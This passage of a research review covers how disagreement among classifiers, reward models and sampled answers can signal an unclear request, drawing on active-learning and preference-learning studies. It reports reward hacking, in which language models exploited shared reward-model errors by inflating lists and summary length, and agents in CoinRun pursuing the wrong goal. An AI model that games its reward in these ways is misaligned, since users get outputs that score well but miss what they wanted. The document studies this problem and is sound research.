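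ACE could also be used to test for ambiguity. Daniels and colleagues propose training with a range of lower bounds on the mix rate and watching the loss on held-out data. When the bound is below the true mix rate, there are enough genuine conflicts to satisfy it, and the loss should stay low. When the bound is above the true rate, ACE has to push the models apart on cases where the concepts agree, and the loss should rise. The signal was very strong on artificial image sets and moderately strong on realistic ones. In principle, a task with no ambiguity would show a rise at any bound above zero, but the experiments did not include such a task, since their mix rates ranged from 0.1 to 1. Daniels and colleagues also knew the true mix rates when they chose the cut-off for a "rise".

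### A control for manufactured disagreement

The Detectron, introduced by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tests for changes in the kind of input a classifier receives. To account for disagreement created by training models to disagree, the method measures how much of it training can produce on familiar data.

1. Start with a classifier f and its labelled training data.
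2. Train new models to agree with f on the training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new, unlabelled cases.
3. Train other models in the same way, but have them disagree with f on held-back cases from the original source.
4. Compare the two rates of disagreement. If the rate is clearly higher on the new cases, the inputs have probably changed in a way that matters to the classifier.

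Agreement on the training data must take priority over disagreement on new cases, so Ginsberg and colleagues weight each disagreement on n new cases by 1/(n + 1). With ten new cases, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11, less than one correct prediction on the training data. The test outperformed earlier methods for detecting such changes, particularly with as few as ten new cases.

The comparison removes disagreement that the training procedure could have produced on any inputs. It would work well for the blue square, because models that fit the training data can easily disagree about blue squares but should disagree less about additional red squares and blue circles. It would also flag the almost edge-on square or a photograph from a new camera, where the user's intent is clear. The Detectron can show that the training data doesn't determine how to classify the new cases, but a system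 would still have to work out whether only the user can supply the missing information.

Testing whether disagreement reflects unclear intent would require pairs of tasks with the same target data. In one task, the training data would include a few labelled blue squares, which would settle whether shape or colour mattered. In the other, it would include none. Blue squares would be an equally unusual kind of input in both tasks, and the network and the strength of the reward for disagreement would be the same. If the models disagreed about new blue squares equally often in both tasks, their disagreement would be no reason to ask for clarification. Researchers could run this test on DivDis, D-BAT and ACE with existing datasets, since ordinary Waterbirds and Waterbirds-CC already form such a pair.

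## Label-query experiments: does asking where models are unsure reveal the intended task?

A question helps only if the answer changes what the system does. Active learning researchers test this by letting a model select which cases a person labels, retraining it on those labels, and measuring how fast it improves. Their experiments show whether the cases a model is unsure about are the ones that reveal the intended task, and whether several models identify such cases better than one.

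### Choosing which cases to label

Most of these experiments use pool-based active learning. The learner starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones.

1. Train one or more models on the labelled cases.
2. Score every case in the pool by how uncertain its label seems.
3. Ask a person to label the highest-scoring cases.
4. Add the answers to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

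With one model, the simplest score is least confidence,

a(x) = −max over y of p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y. With a committee C of several models, a common score is vote entropy,

V(x) = −Σ over y of (v(y)/|C|) × log₂(v(y)/|C|),

where v(y) is the number of models that vote for label y.

Suppose one model gives a blue square a 0.6 probability of "keep". The square's least-confidence score is −0.6, close to the maximum of −0.5 for two labels. If three models in a committee of five vote "keep" and two vote "discard", the vote entropy is 0.97 bits out of a maximum of 1. A red square that the single model would keep with probability 0.95, and that all five committee models would keep, has a least-confidence score of −0.95 and a vote entropy of 0. Both methods would ask about the blue square first.

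The methods differ when the single model confidently applies the wrong rule. If it sorts by colour and gives the blue square a 0.02 probability of "keep", the score is −0.98 and the system asks about something else. A committee would still flag the blue square if at least one member sorts by shape.

### One pretrained model's doubts

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether active learning can resolve an ambiguous task. They took models pretrained on large collections of images or text, fine-tuned them on a small labelled set, and compared random queries with queries about the examples on which a single model was least confident. Two of the four datasets, Waterbirds and Treeperson, contain spurious features. In Treeperson, the task is to say whether a photograph shows a person, and about nine in ten training pictures with people also contain a building, while most of those without people contain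 a tree. The other two test models under new conditions. iWildCam has photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, and in Amazon the model must predict star ratings from product reviews by new reviewers.

| Dataset | Final gain in accuracy over random queries | How many times fewer labels uncertain queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 |
| iWildCam | 9 points | 1.8 |
| Treeperson | 2 points | 1.6 |
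| Amazon | 1 point | 1.3 |

The last column compares how many labels each method needed to match the final accuracy of random queries. The Waterbirds gain came mainly from birds on mismatched backgrounds, which are the equivalent of blue squares. Accuracy on these pictures rose by 25 points on average. The model had queried them far more often than their share of the pool would predict, although it was given no indication that backgrounds mattered.

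Models without pretraining did no better when they chose which examples to have labelled than when the examples were chosen at random, and sometimes did worse. On Waterbirds, such a model selected more pictures with water in them, regardless of the bird. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it gives the model usable features for both bird and background before the task begins. A linear classifier identified the combination of bird and background correctly 40% of the time with pretrained features and 31% without, compared with 25% by chance. That difference is fairly small to explain the whole effect. Pretraining also has to suit the task. On tissue samples with tumours and on satellite photographs, even a pretrained model did no better by querying uncertain examples than random ones, and sometimes did worse.

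The experiment did not test complete correlation, since only about 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures had matching backgrounds. The model began with 40 labels, and a random set of 40 would include at least one mismatched picture about 87% of the time, so the model usually had some evidence against the background rule from the start. That evidence may partly explain the model's uncertainty. With no mismatched pictures, a model could learn the background rule with full confidence, as the ordinary networks in the planted-feature experiments seem to have done with their planted features, and there would be no uncertainty to prompt a query.

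### When the answers come but the model barely changes

In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) repeated the test with many more labels at the start. Their models began with 4,500 labelled cases and queried labels for another 500, in batches of 100. Least-confidence queries again found the informative cases. On average, about 36% of these queries broke the spurious correlation, compared with 3.6% of random queries.

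The queried labels often made little difference. The table shows percent accuracy on test cases where the spurious correlation does not hold. Dominoes pairs digits with photographs. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether they mention identity groups.

| Dataset | Random queries, ordinary training | Uncertain queries, ordinary training | Random queries, new training method | Uncertain queries, new training method |
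|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 25.4 | 40.6 | 29.1 | 53.3 |
| Waterbirds | 43.8 | 49.6 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| CivilComments | 40.1 | 40.3 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

With ordinary training, asking for labels where the model was unsure helped a good deal on Dominoes, a little on Waterbirds and not at all on CivilComments. Chew and Wang attribute the limited gains to dilution and memorization. The 500 new labels made up only a tenth of the training set, and a large network can memorize the exceptions while still using the spurious feature everywhere else. By contrast, Tamkin and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment added 320 labels to the original 40, so the new labels made up almost nine-tenths of the final set.

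The new training method keeps the answers apart from the older labels. In its one-round form, it minimises

L_old(θ) + L_new(θ − η∇L_old(θ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, L_old and L_new are the errors on the older and the newly labelled cases, and η is the size of a training step. The second term measures how well the network would handle the new cases after one more step of learning from the old ones. Training therefore favours weights from which the older labels lead to a rule that also fits the answers.

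On Waterbirds and CivilComments, querying random cases and training with this method worked better than querying uncertain cases and training in the ordinary way. How the network learned from the answers mattered more on these datasets than which cases it asked about. Similarly, an AI system could detect an ambiguity, ask about it and receive a clear reply, yet still behave much as before, especially if the reply is just one more example among thousands.

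### What a set of models adds

A set of models can tell the blue square from the drop test, which a single probability cannot. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give a formula that splits the total doubt about a label into two parts. Let p̄ be the average of the models' predictions, and let k* be the label that p̄ favours. Then

1 − maxₖ p̄ₖ = avg(1 − maxₖ pₖ) + avg(maxₖ pₖ − pₖ*),

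where the averages run over the models. The left side is the total doubt about the label. On the right are the models' own doubt and their disagreement about which label is most likely.

| Case | Two models' probabilities of "keep" | Total doubt | Own doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square, one shape model and one colour model | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drop test with known even odds | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
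| Same label, different confidence | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Least confidence measures only the total doubt, which is the same for the first two cases.

Hofman and colleagues used dropout to create sets of models, then compared three ways of measuring their disagreement on handwritten digits, clothing and medical images. Disagreement over the predicted label worked best. The other two measures also count differences in confidence between models that predict the same label, which wasted some of the labelling budget. The study compared these measures only with one another, so it does not show that disagreement works better than a single model's confidence.

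A later benchmark by an overlapping team, reported in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), makes that comparison for many methods on two tables of data and on CIFAR-10. The results are mostly unfavourable to sets. On the tables, no method beat using a single network and querying the cases where its two most likely labels had nearly equal probabilities. With two labels, this rule picks the same cases as least confidence. Most methods did not even beat a single network with random queries. Total doubt was consistently a better guide than disagreement alone.

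On CIFAR-10, sets of networks clearly beat the single network, mainly because averaging several networks gave better predictions. Sets trained on randomly chosen examples already matched a single network trained on examples it had selected for labeling. A developer who saw only the final accuracy might wrongly attribute most of the improvement to choosing examples by disagreement.

Results in chemistry are also mixed. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) covers models that predict the energies and forces of groups of atoms. In one set of tests, disagreement among six models tracked their errors well, with rank correlations of 0.88 for energy and 0.70 for forces. But in some tests on chemical reactions, selecting queries using scores computed from one pretrained model's internal features worked much better than using disagreement among a committee of models. The comparison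 depended on the dataset and the error measure.

None of these tests involves a user whose wishes are unclear, so they are limited as evidence against the proposal. Hofman and colleagues suggest that labels are noisiest near the boundary between two classes, and that labelling examples there helps a model place the boundary even if the models agree. A single model's uncertainty is therefore useful for improving accuracy, but using it to decide when to ask what somebody wants would probably lead to unnecessary questions. The benchmark is good evidence that using a set of models may not reduce the number of labels needed, but it does not test whether a set is better than a single model at recognising unclear intent.

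### Near-optimal trees as the committee

An ordinary committee may include poor models, whose disagreement reveals little about the task. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nugyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) therefore uses only near-optimal decision trees, which it enumerates with TreeFARMS. Many of these trees make the same predictions in different ways. The method groups trees that agree on every unlabelled case, keeps one from each group, and requests a label for the case with the highest vote entropy.

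Duplicate trees can hide a conflict, just as they can lower the conflict ratio. Suppose eight near-optimal trees express the same rule and would keep the blue square, while two others, each with its own rule, would discard it. If all ten trees vote, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Removing the duplicates gives each distinct rule one vote, so the vote becomes one to two and the entropy rises to 0.92 bits.

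Nugyen and colleagues tested this on Iris (flower measurements), two artificial logic problems (MONK-1 and MONK-3), COMPAS, and a survey about accepting coupons for a bar. They compared it with random queries, with a committee of 100 trees from a random forest, and with a version that kept the duplicates. Near-optimal trees generally did better than the random forest, by up to 20% on MONK-1. Removing duplicates made little difference, and the version that kept them was sometimes slightly better. Nugyen and colleagues think this is because complex rules can be written as more different trees, which gives them more votes.

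The near-optimal trees both chose the queries and made the final predictions, so part of their lead may come from better predictions rather than better queries, as it did for the networks on CIFAR-10. No experiment compared disagreement with a single model's confidence as a way to choose queries. The abstract mentions faster convergence in theory, but the paper leaves the proof for future work. Runs were also slow for such small problems, averaging about 3 minutes on Iris and 8.5 hours on COMPAS, even after COMPAS was cut to 200 people.

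*REALITrees*, by largely the same team, fills two of these gaps. It makes the final predictions with a single tree of the same type regardless of how the queries were chosen, and its baselines include querying where a single tree is least confident. It can also weight the near-optimal trees' votes in proportion to exp(−βL), where L is a tree's training error plus a penalty for complexity and β controls how strongly the weights favour better trees. On 20 real datasets, the median number of labels the near-optimal committee needed to reach a given share of the possible improvement was less than half the number for random queries. Single-tree confidence and random forests matched this on some datasets but needed more than twice as many labels as random queries on others.

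This is the most direct evidence that a set of near-optimal models can select better questions than one model. But the single model was a weak baseline. A small tree sorts cases into a few groups and gives every case in a group the same probability, so its confidence can't be used to choose between cases in the same group. A neural network's probabilities can distinguish cases much more finely, which may be why the single networks in the *probly* benchmark were so hard to beat.

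The near-optimal committee was also much slower, with a median run time on the real datasets of about 4,900 seconds, compared with 250 for the single tree. That may be acceptable when a doctor has to supply each label, but a user would not wait that long for an assistant to decide whether to ask a question.

The committee did badly when trees were the wrong kind of model. In one artificial task, the correct label depended on a weighted sum of 20 features, which small trees can only approximate. Random queries beat every tree committee, although near-optimal trees did better than random forests. In another task, with only 100 cases and up to 26 useless features, the tree committees started out worse than both random queries and queries chosen by a single tree's confidence. Their members disagreed about patterns that existed only by chance. The members' rules all fit the data, but none was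 the rule the labels followed.

### How noise lets rival rules back in

Semenova and colleagues found that label noise enlarges the set of near-optimal models and makes their predictions more varied. Nugyen and colleagues build on this finding and treat the added variety as an advantage, because a more varied committee can cover more explanations. But label noise can also lead to unnecessary questions in a system that asks for clarification whenever its models disagree.

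Suppose the user sorts by shape and has labelled 100 objects, of which 10 are blue squares or red circles. Without noise, the shape rule makes no errors and the colour rule gets those 10 wrong. Now suppose a share f of all the labels is flipped at random. The expected error of the shape rule is f. The colour rule is wrong about a share f of the 90 ordinary objects and a share 1 − f of the 10 conflicting ones, so the gap between the rules is

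0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) − f = 0.1 × (1 − 2f).

With no noise, the gap is 10 percentage points, and a tolerance of 0.05 excludes the colour rule. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gap shrinks to 5 points, so the colour rule qualifies as near-optimal. The system would then ask whether the user meant shape or colour, although what the user wants has not changed.

That question might be reasonable with only 10 conflicting objects and so many errors, but not with 100,000 objects in the same proportions. The labels would then follow shape on about 7,500 of the 10,000 conflicting objects, which is overwhelming evidence for the shape rule, but the gap would still be 5 points. A fixed tolerance therefore produces the same false alarm however much evidence the user supplies. *REALITrees* makes the problem worse by setting its tolerance as a percentage of the best tree's penalised error, because noise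 raises that error and so widens the tolerance.

Label noise undermined the choice of queries in the experiments only when it was extreme. With a quarter of the labels flipped in an artificial task, the near-optimal committee in *REALITrees* levelled off nearly 100 queries earlier than random forests did. With 45% flipped, it had no advantage. But every method in that comparison had to ask a question every round, so the results cannot show how many questions were unnecessary.

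### What an answer is used for

A person's label can settle a single case, help choose between hypotheses, or reveal that the task was unclear. The experiments mostly measure how well labels help choose between hypotheses, because they test accuracy on cases the person didn't label. On Waterbirds, accuracy improves largely because the model learns to rely on the bird instead of the background. On iWildCam, the improvement may come just as much from seeing more examples of rare animals, which is ordinary learning and has little to do with competing interpretations.

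The experiments do not measure whether a system can detect that a task is unclear. Pool-based active learning ranks the cases and asks about the top ones even if every case is easy. *REALITrees* also widens the tolerance at the start until at least two trees qualify, because disagreement requires more than one tree. These choices make sense for someone who has already decided to collect 300 labels. A system that must decide whether to interrupt its user at all needs a score that stays low when the task is clear.

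Tamkin and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied the strength of the spurious correlation in Waterbirds. As the share of birds on matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 95%, the model's queries focused more on mismatched pictures, relative to how common those pictures were, and the benefit over random queries grew. The pattern of queries therefore reflected how ambiguous the task was, but to interpret it, the researchers had to know to check the background.

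The number of distinct rules left in the near-optimal set might be a more general signal. On Iris, Nugyen and colleagues found between about 7 and 22,000 distinct patterns of predictions, depending on the tolerance and the stage of the process. The number fell to one once the model had enough labels, and a system could stop asking at that point. However, some of the fall is automatic, because the method compares trees only on unlabelled cases, and each query removes one. When only one case is left, with two possible labels, there can be at most two patterns.

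The person labeling the data may not notice the ambiguity either. Someone labeling 320 Waterbirds pictures answers "waterbird" or "landbird" each time, and the procedure includes nothing about backgrounds.

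## Reward models and agents: disagreement about the goal

A classifier that has learned the wrong rule puts objects in the wrong pile, but an agent may pursue a wrong goal skilfully for a long time. Developers often specify goals with a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to score an agent's behaviour or a language model's answers. Those judgments can fit more than one goal, just as red squares and blue circles fit both sorting by shape and sorting by colour.

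### Learning a goal from comparisons

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, so developers show them two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

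A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers can then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score.

Several reward models can fit the same comparisons. Suppose people have only compared long, accurate answers with short, inaccurate ones, and always preferred the long, accurate ones. A model that rewards length and a model that rewards accuracy both predict every choice. They disagree only when a short, accurate answer is compared with a long, inaccurate one.

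To detect such conflicts, a system has to compare differences between scores, because raw scores have no fixed zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the preference probabilities. One model might score two responses 5 and 3, and another might score them 1 and −1. The raw scores look very different, but both models have a difference of 2 and make the same prediction. A system that compared raw scores would see a dispute where there is none. With M reward models, a better measure is the variance of the differences,

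V = (1 / (M − 1)) × Σᵢ (Δᵢ − Δ̄)²,

where Δᵢ = rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂) and Δ̄ is the average of the Δᵢ.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) examined both quantities in ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. On each of four test sets, the variance of the raw scores for the preferred response averaged more than 4. The difference in score between the two responses also varied substantially across models, so different zero points do not explain all the disagreement.

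Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan built all ten of these models from one network. They partly trained it, attached nine more output layers, and then trained only the output layers, with everything else frozen. All ten models therefore used the same internal features and could differ only in how they weighted them. Their disagreement shows how much randomness in training can matter, but if the shared network had not learned to represent accuracy, none of the ten could have rewarded it.

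The variance can also be high when the models prefer the same response. If one model scores the first response 1 point above the second and another scores it 5 points above, the differences have a variance of 8, but both models favour the first response. Differences of 2 and −2 have the same variance, but there the models favour opposite responses. Only the second case gives a system a reason to ask which response the user wants.

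Disagreement among reward models can make a system more cautious without having it ask the user any questions. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan changed the training of language models so that they stayed closer to their original behaviour where the reward estimates were uncertain. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times without it, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true rewards. The risk of ending up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5%, while the average score stayed about the same. The method protects against bad reward estimates, but caution alone doesn't help the system learn whether the user wanted length or accuracy.

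### The coin and the right-hand wall

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent can learn the wrong goal without losing any reward in training. The agent earns a reward only when it gets a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When researchers move the coin, standard agents still run to the right and pick it up only by accident. In one level, one of these agents jumped over the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

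ACE trains models to disagree on selected unlabelled cases. In this game, its agent explored levels with the coin in random places and received no reward information there. ACE recovered both goals as separate reward functions. The system could then show a person two pictures, one of a situation that each function scored highly, and ask which showed success. A single answer settled the goal for every level. The agent could also pursue both goals without asking.

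The developers compared these agents with a baseline that alternated at random between moving right and jumping right. A standard agent did slightly better than this baseline. The agent that pursued both goals beat the baseline by twice as much as the standard agent did, and the agent that received one answer beat it by more than four times as much. Because the standard agent's lead was small, the improvements may be smaller than these multiples suggest. For example, if the baseline had finished 50% of levels and the standard agent 55%, the other two would have finished 60% and more than 70%.

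Asking was worthwhile here because one answer helped on every later level. But this was an informal demonstration in one game, with two goals that the developers knew about beforehand. It didn't test ACE on training levels that already settled the goal, so it doesn't show whether ACE would have asked a needless question. An agent can pursue both goals only when they are compatible. It can get the coin and then go right, but it can't both keep and discard a blue square.

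*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) used the same game to study agents that can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. It tested several rules for deciding when to ask, and help consistently improved performance. However, the rules that relied on the agent's internal state tended to call the mentor only after the agent had gone wrong. Further tests suggested that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent can detect that it is stuck against a wall, but it cannot consider beforehand whether the coin matters. When ACE works, it avoids this problem by making the models learn the second goal before anyone has to choose between the two.

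### Shared pretraining and shared mistakes

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, and those built from the same one may make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5, a language model, five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text used in each run. They fine-tuned each of the five into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for an assistant's answers. To keep raw scores comparable, they added a small penalty during training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair of responses towards zero.

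The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on assistant answers, with standard deviations below one point. The models agreed much less when each had to choose the best of many new responses. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same response.

| Task | Responses to choose from | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
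|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| Summaries | 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| Assistant answers | 16 | 54.7% | 43.6% | 6.3% |
| Assistant answers | 32 | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

Models from the same pretraining run also overrated the same responses. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models from the same run scored those summaries 2.63, and models from other runs scored them 2.35. If the scores from other runs are closer to the truth, the related models shared about half of the first model's exaggeration. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model five times and compares the results will therefore see too little disagreement, and the system will fail to ask some necessary questions. Pretraining five large models would help but is expensive.

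Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the scores of several reward models improved the choice of summaries. They used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those of the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when the models came from one pretraining run and to 90.0% when they came from different runs.

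Even reward models from different runs made some of the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to get high scores from all five, about half of the assistant's answers came out as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. Summaries became about twice as long, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. In the third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. Getting a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model is called reward hacking.

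The lists are a particularly bad sign for the proposal. The comparisons contained almost no information about whether people liked lists, and a system that relies on disagreement needs its models to differ on such gaps in the instructions. Yet three of the five reward models, used alone, also pushed the share of lists to about half. The other two may have favored lists less, and a system that compared all five scores might have detected this, but averaging the scores hid any such difference from the language model.

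Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models in a set tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses but disagree too little far from their training data. Training a language model on their scores pushes its responses far from that data, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. These reward models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the gap between related and unrelated models persisted as size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

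### Sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

A measure of distance from the training data might catch some of the shared mistakes. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to predict which of two responses people prefer. The network outputs a predicted preference and an uncertainty score that rises as a comparison becomes less like those in training. A near-even preference does not raise the score by itself, because Xu and colleagues regard such ties as part of human taste, which a better judge could not remove. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and stronger language model, and uses its verdict instead.

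They tested this on two sets of comparisons with known answers, measuring accuracy when the judge received the most uncertain comparisons and when it received the same number chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain comparisons sent | Random comparisons sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
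| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Sending every comparison to the judge raised it to 92.3% and 88.1%. On RewardBench, the system got most of that gain with fewer than half of the calls.

The largest gains came in subjects with objectively right answers. With 44.1% of the RM-Bench comparisons sent to the judge, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in programming, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% in ordinary chat. The judge had no information about any particular user's wishes, so the uncertainty it resolved came mostly from the first model's lack of skill or knowledge. If the system had sent those comparisons to the user instead, many of the questions would have been unnecessary.

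The system could therefore consult a stronger judge first and ask the user only if the judge couldn't decide either. The judge in this experiment could already declare a tie, which the system treated as a 50% preference. Xu and colleagues did not pass ties on to people, but they suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to human annotators. Consulting the judge first would fail whenever it confidently guessed what the user meant, which is a serious risk if it learned what makes a good answer from much the same text as the reward model.

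### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Each answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so developers would like to ask only the most useful questions. A common rule is to choose the comparison with the highest expected information gain,

G = H(p̄) − avg H(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that model i gives to the first response, p̄ is the average of these probabilities, and H is entropy, a measure of doubt in bits. As in Hofman and colleagues' formula, subtracting the models' own doubt from the total leaves their disagreement. For the two models with differences of 2 and −2, the gain is 0.47 bits. For the two with differences of 1 and 5, it is only 0.13 bits, even though the variance is the same.

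Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared chosen questions with random ones on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. The learner could ask for 60 comparisons per task. A computer generated the answers from a known reward and flipped about 5% to 10% of them. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of representing uncertainty and scored each by how quickly it learned to predict the preferences.

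Choosing questions instead of asking random ones raised this score by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, a clear improvement. Two other methods gained 0.04 and 0.03. A method based on dropout did no better than with random questions, and Zhou and Biyik's own method gained a statistically insignificant 0.01. But when both chose their questions, Zhou and Biyik's method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. These averages imply that it would still have scored higher if its own questions had been random. As in Chew and Wang's experiments, how a system learned from the answers could matter more than which questions it asked.

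Of the three rules for choosing questions, only expected information gain did at least as well as random questions for all five methods. Picking the comparison on which the models' predicted labels varied most did worse than random questions for at least one method, which is evidence against using raw disagreement to choose questions. However, the simulated user always had one fixed goal, and the experiment did not test whether a question was needed at all.

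Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a learner should ask about comparisons whose winner is still unsettled, even if it is less certain about the exact scores elsewhere. Suppose it estimates one score difference as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.1 ± 0.5. The first estimate is vaguer, but the first response wins anywhere between 1 and 5. In the second comparison either response could win. Their rule picks the comparison with the largest value of

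D − |Δ|,

where Δ is the estimated difference and D is the margin of error. The first comparison scores −1 and the second scores 0.4, so the learner asks about the second.

They prove that this can save many questions. In their example, all but one of d unrelated comparisons have clear winners, and the remaining one has a small true difference s. A method that only reduces the margins of error needs on the order of d/s² answers, while theirs needs about d + 1/s². With d = 100 and s = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule also did better than choosing questions at random and four other methods on a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic.

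However, the rule may choose the wrong questions for a system that needs to find out what its user means. With a true difference of 0.1, people prefer the better response only about 52% of the time, so the learner would use about half of its 200 questions on a choice that hardly matters. Zhao and Jun aim to identify the better response in every pair, which makes sense when building a reward model, but when two responses are this similar, an assistant could give either one without asking.

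### When people want different things

All these methods assume that one set of preferences lies behind the answers, so asking more questions of the same kind will not resolve disagreement among the people answering. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated answers with labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted the preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers and note that their own method is designed for one person at a time.

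Disagreement between reward models can then be an accurate record of disagreement between people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, build sets of reward models for this purpose. If 70% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. For a set of models with weights αⱼ that add up to 1, the weighted share favouring y₁ is

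p̂ = Σⱼ αⱼ × 1[rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)].

The set is perfectly pairwise calibrated if p̂ equals p*, the true share of people who prefer y₁, for every pair of responses. Otherwise its error is the average of (p̂ − p*)².

A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% preference, using a score difference of about 0.85. But a language model trained to maximise that score tends to give everyone the blunt answer. A calibrated set includes a separate reward function for the minority's view, which developers can use to train another language model. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fairly small set is enough, because the number of models needed depends on the permitted error and not on the number of annotators. In their experiments, calibrated sets matched the annotators' split better than the best possible single reward function that always picks one winner.

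For such a set, a 70–30 split is the correct output. A system that treated the split as a sign of unclear instructions would keep asking for clarification, and no amount of training data would remove the split. The split alone is also not enough to identify its cause. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a definite preference, so if annotators answered at random, the method would record their random answers as a difference of opinion.

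The shares also don't show which preferences are held by the same people. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a blunt answer to a medical question, and half prefer a joke in a birthday message. These may be the same people, or those who want blunt medical advice may be the ones who dislike jokes, and the shares would be the same either way. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can fit the same data, so the models in a calibrated set need not correspond to any real group. A user's choice of the blunt answer therefore doesn't show whether they want the joke, and a system that assumes it does may be relying on an accident of how the models were built.

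Developers could learn more about a split in the answers by recording who gave each one and repeating some comparisons with the same people. If each person answers consistently but people differ from one another, the split is a real difference in preferences. If the same person's answers keep changing, that person may be undecided or may not care.

The system should ask the people whom the choice affects. When an answer is for one person, it should ask that person which version they want, since they may not share the majority's taste. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the system picks the language model that best matches a user's declared preference. For open-ended advice, they suggest showing a range of answers or combining them into one, which may make a question unnecessary. They also suggest picking a model with probability proportional to its weight, which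 suits creative work but would be a poor way to settle a dispute.

An AI should ask a different question when a decision binds several people. If the colleague who sorts by shape and the one who sorts by colour share a robot, the robot should tell both that their rules conflict on blue squares and ask them, or someone with authority over both, which rule to use.

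## Language models: do differing answers reveal an unclear request?

Most developers can't afford to train several large language models just to compare them, so they usually take several answers from one model instead. A language model chooses each piece of its output partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If the request is unclear, some answers may follow one reading and some another, and the system can then ask the user which one they meant.

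### Samples instead of models

These samples are not strictly a near-optimal set, because they come from a single model and a request has no labelled data for computing an error. If the answers are programs, each can serve as a hypothesis about what the user wants, but a program that misreads the request or contains a bug counts as much as a correct one.

Comparing separate models can help distinguish an unclear rule from a noisy outcome. Sampling one model repeatedly lacks this advantage, because the samples show only how often the model gives each answer. An even split between "keep" and "discard" could come from two readings of the request, or from one reading and an outcome nobody can predict.

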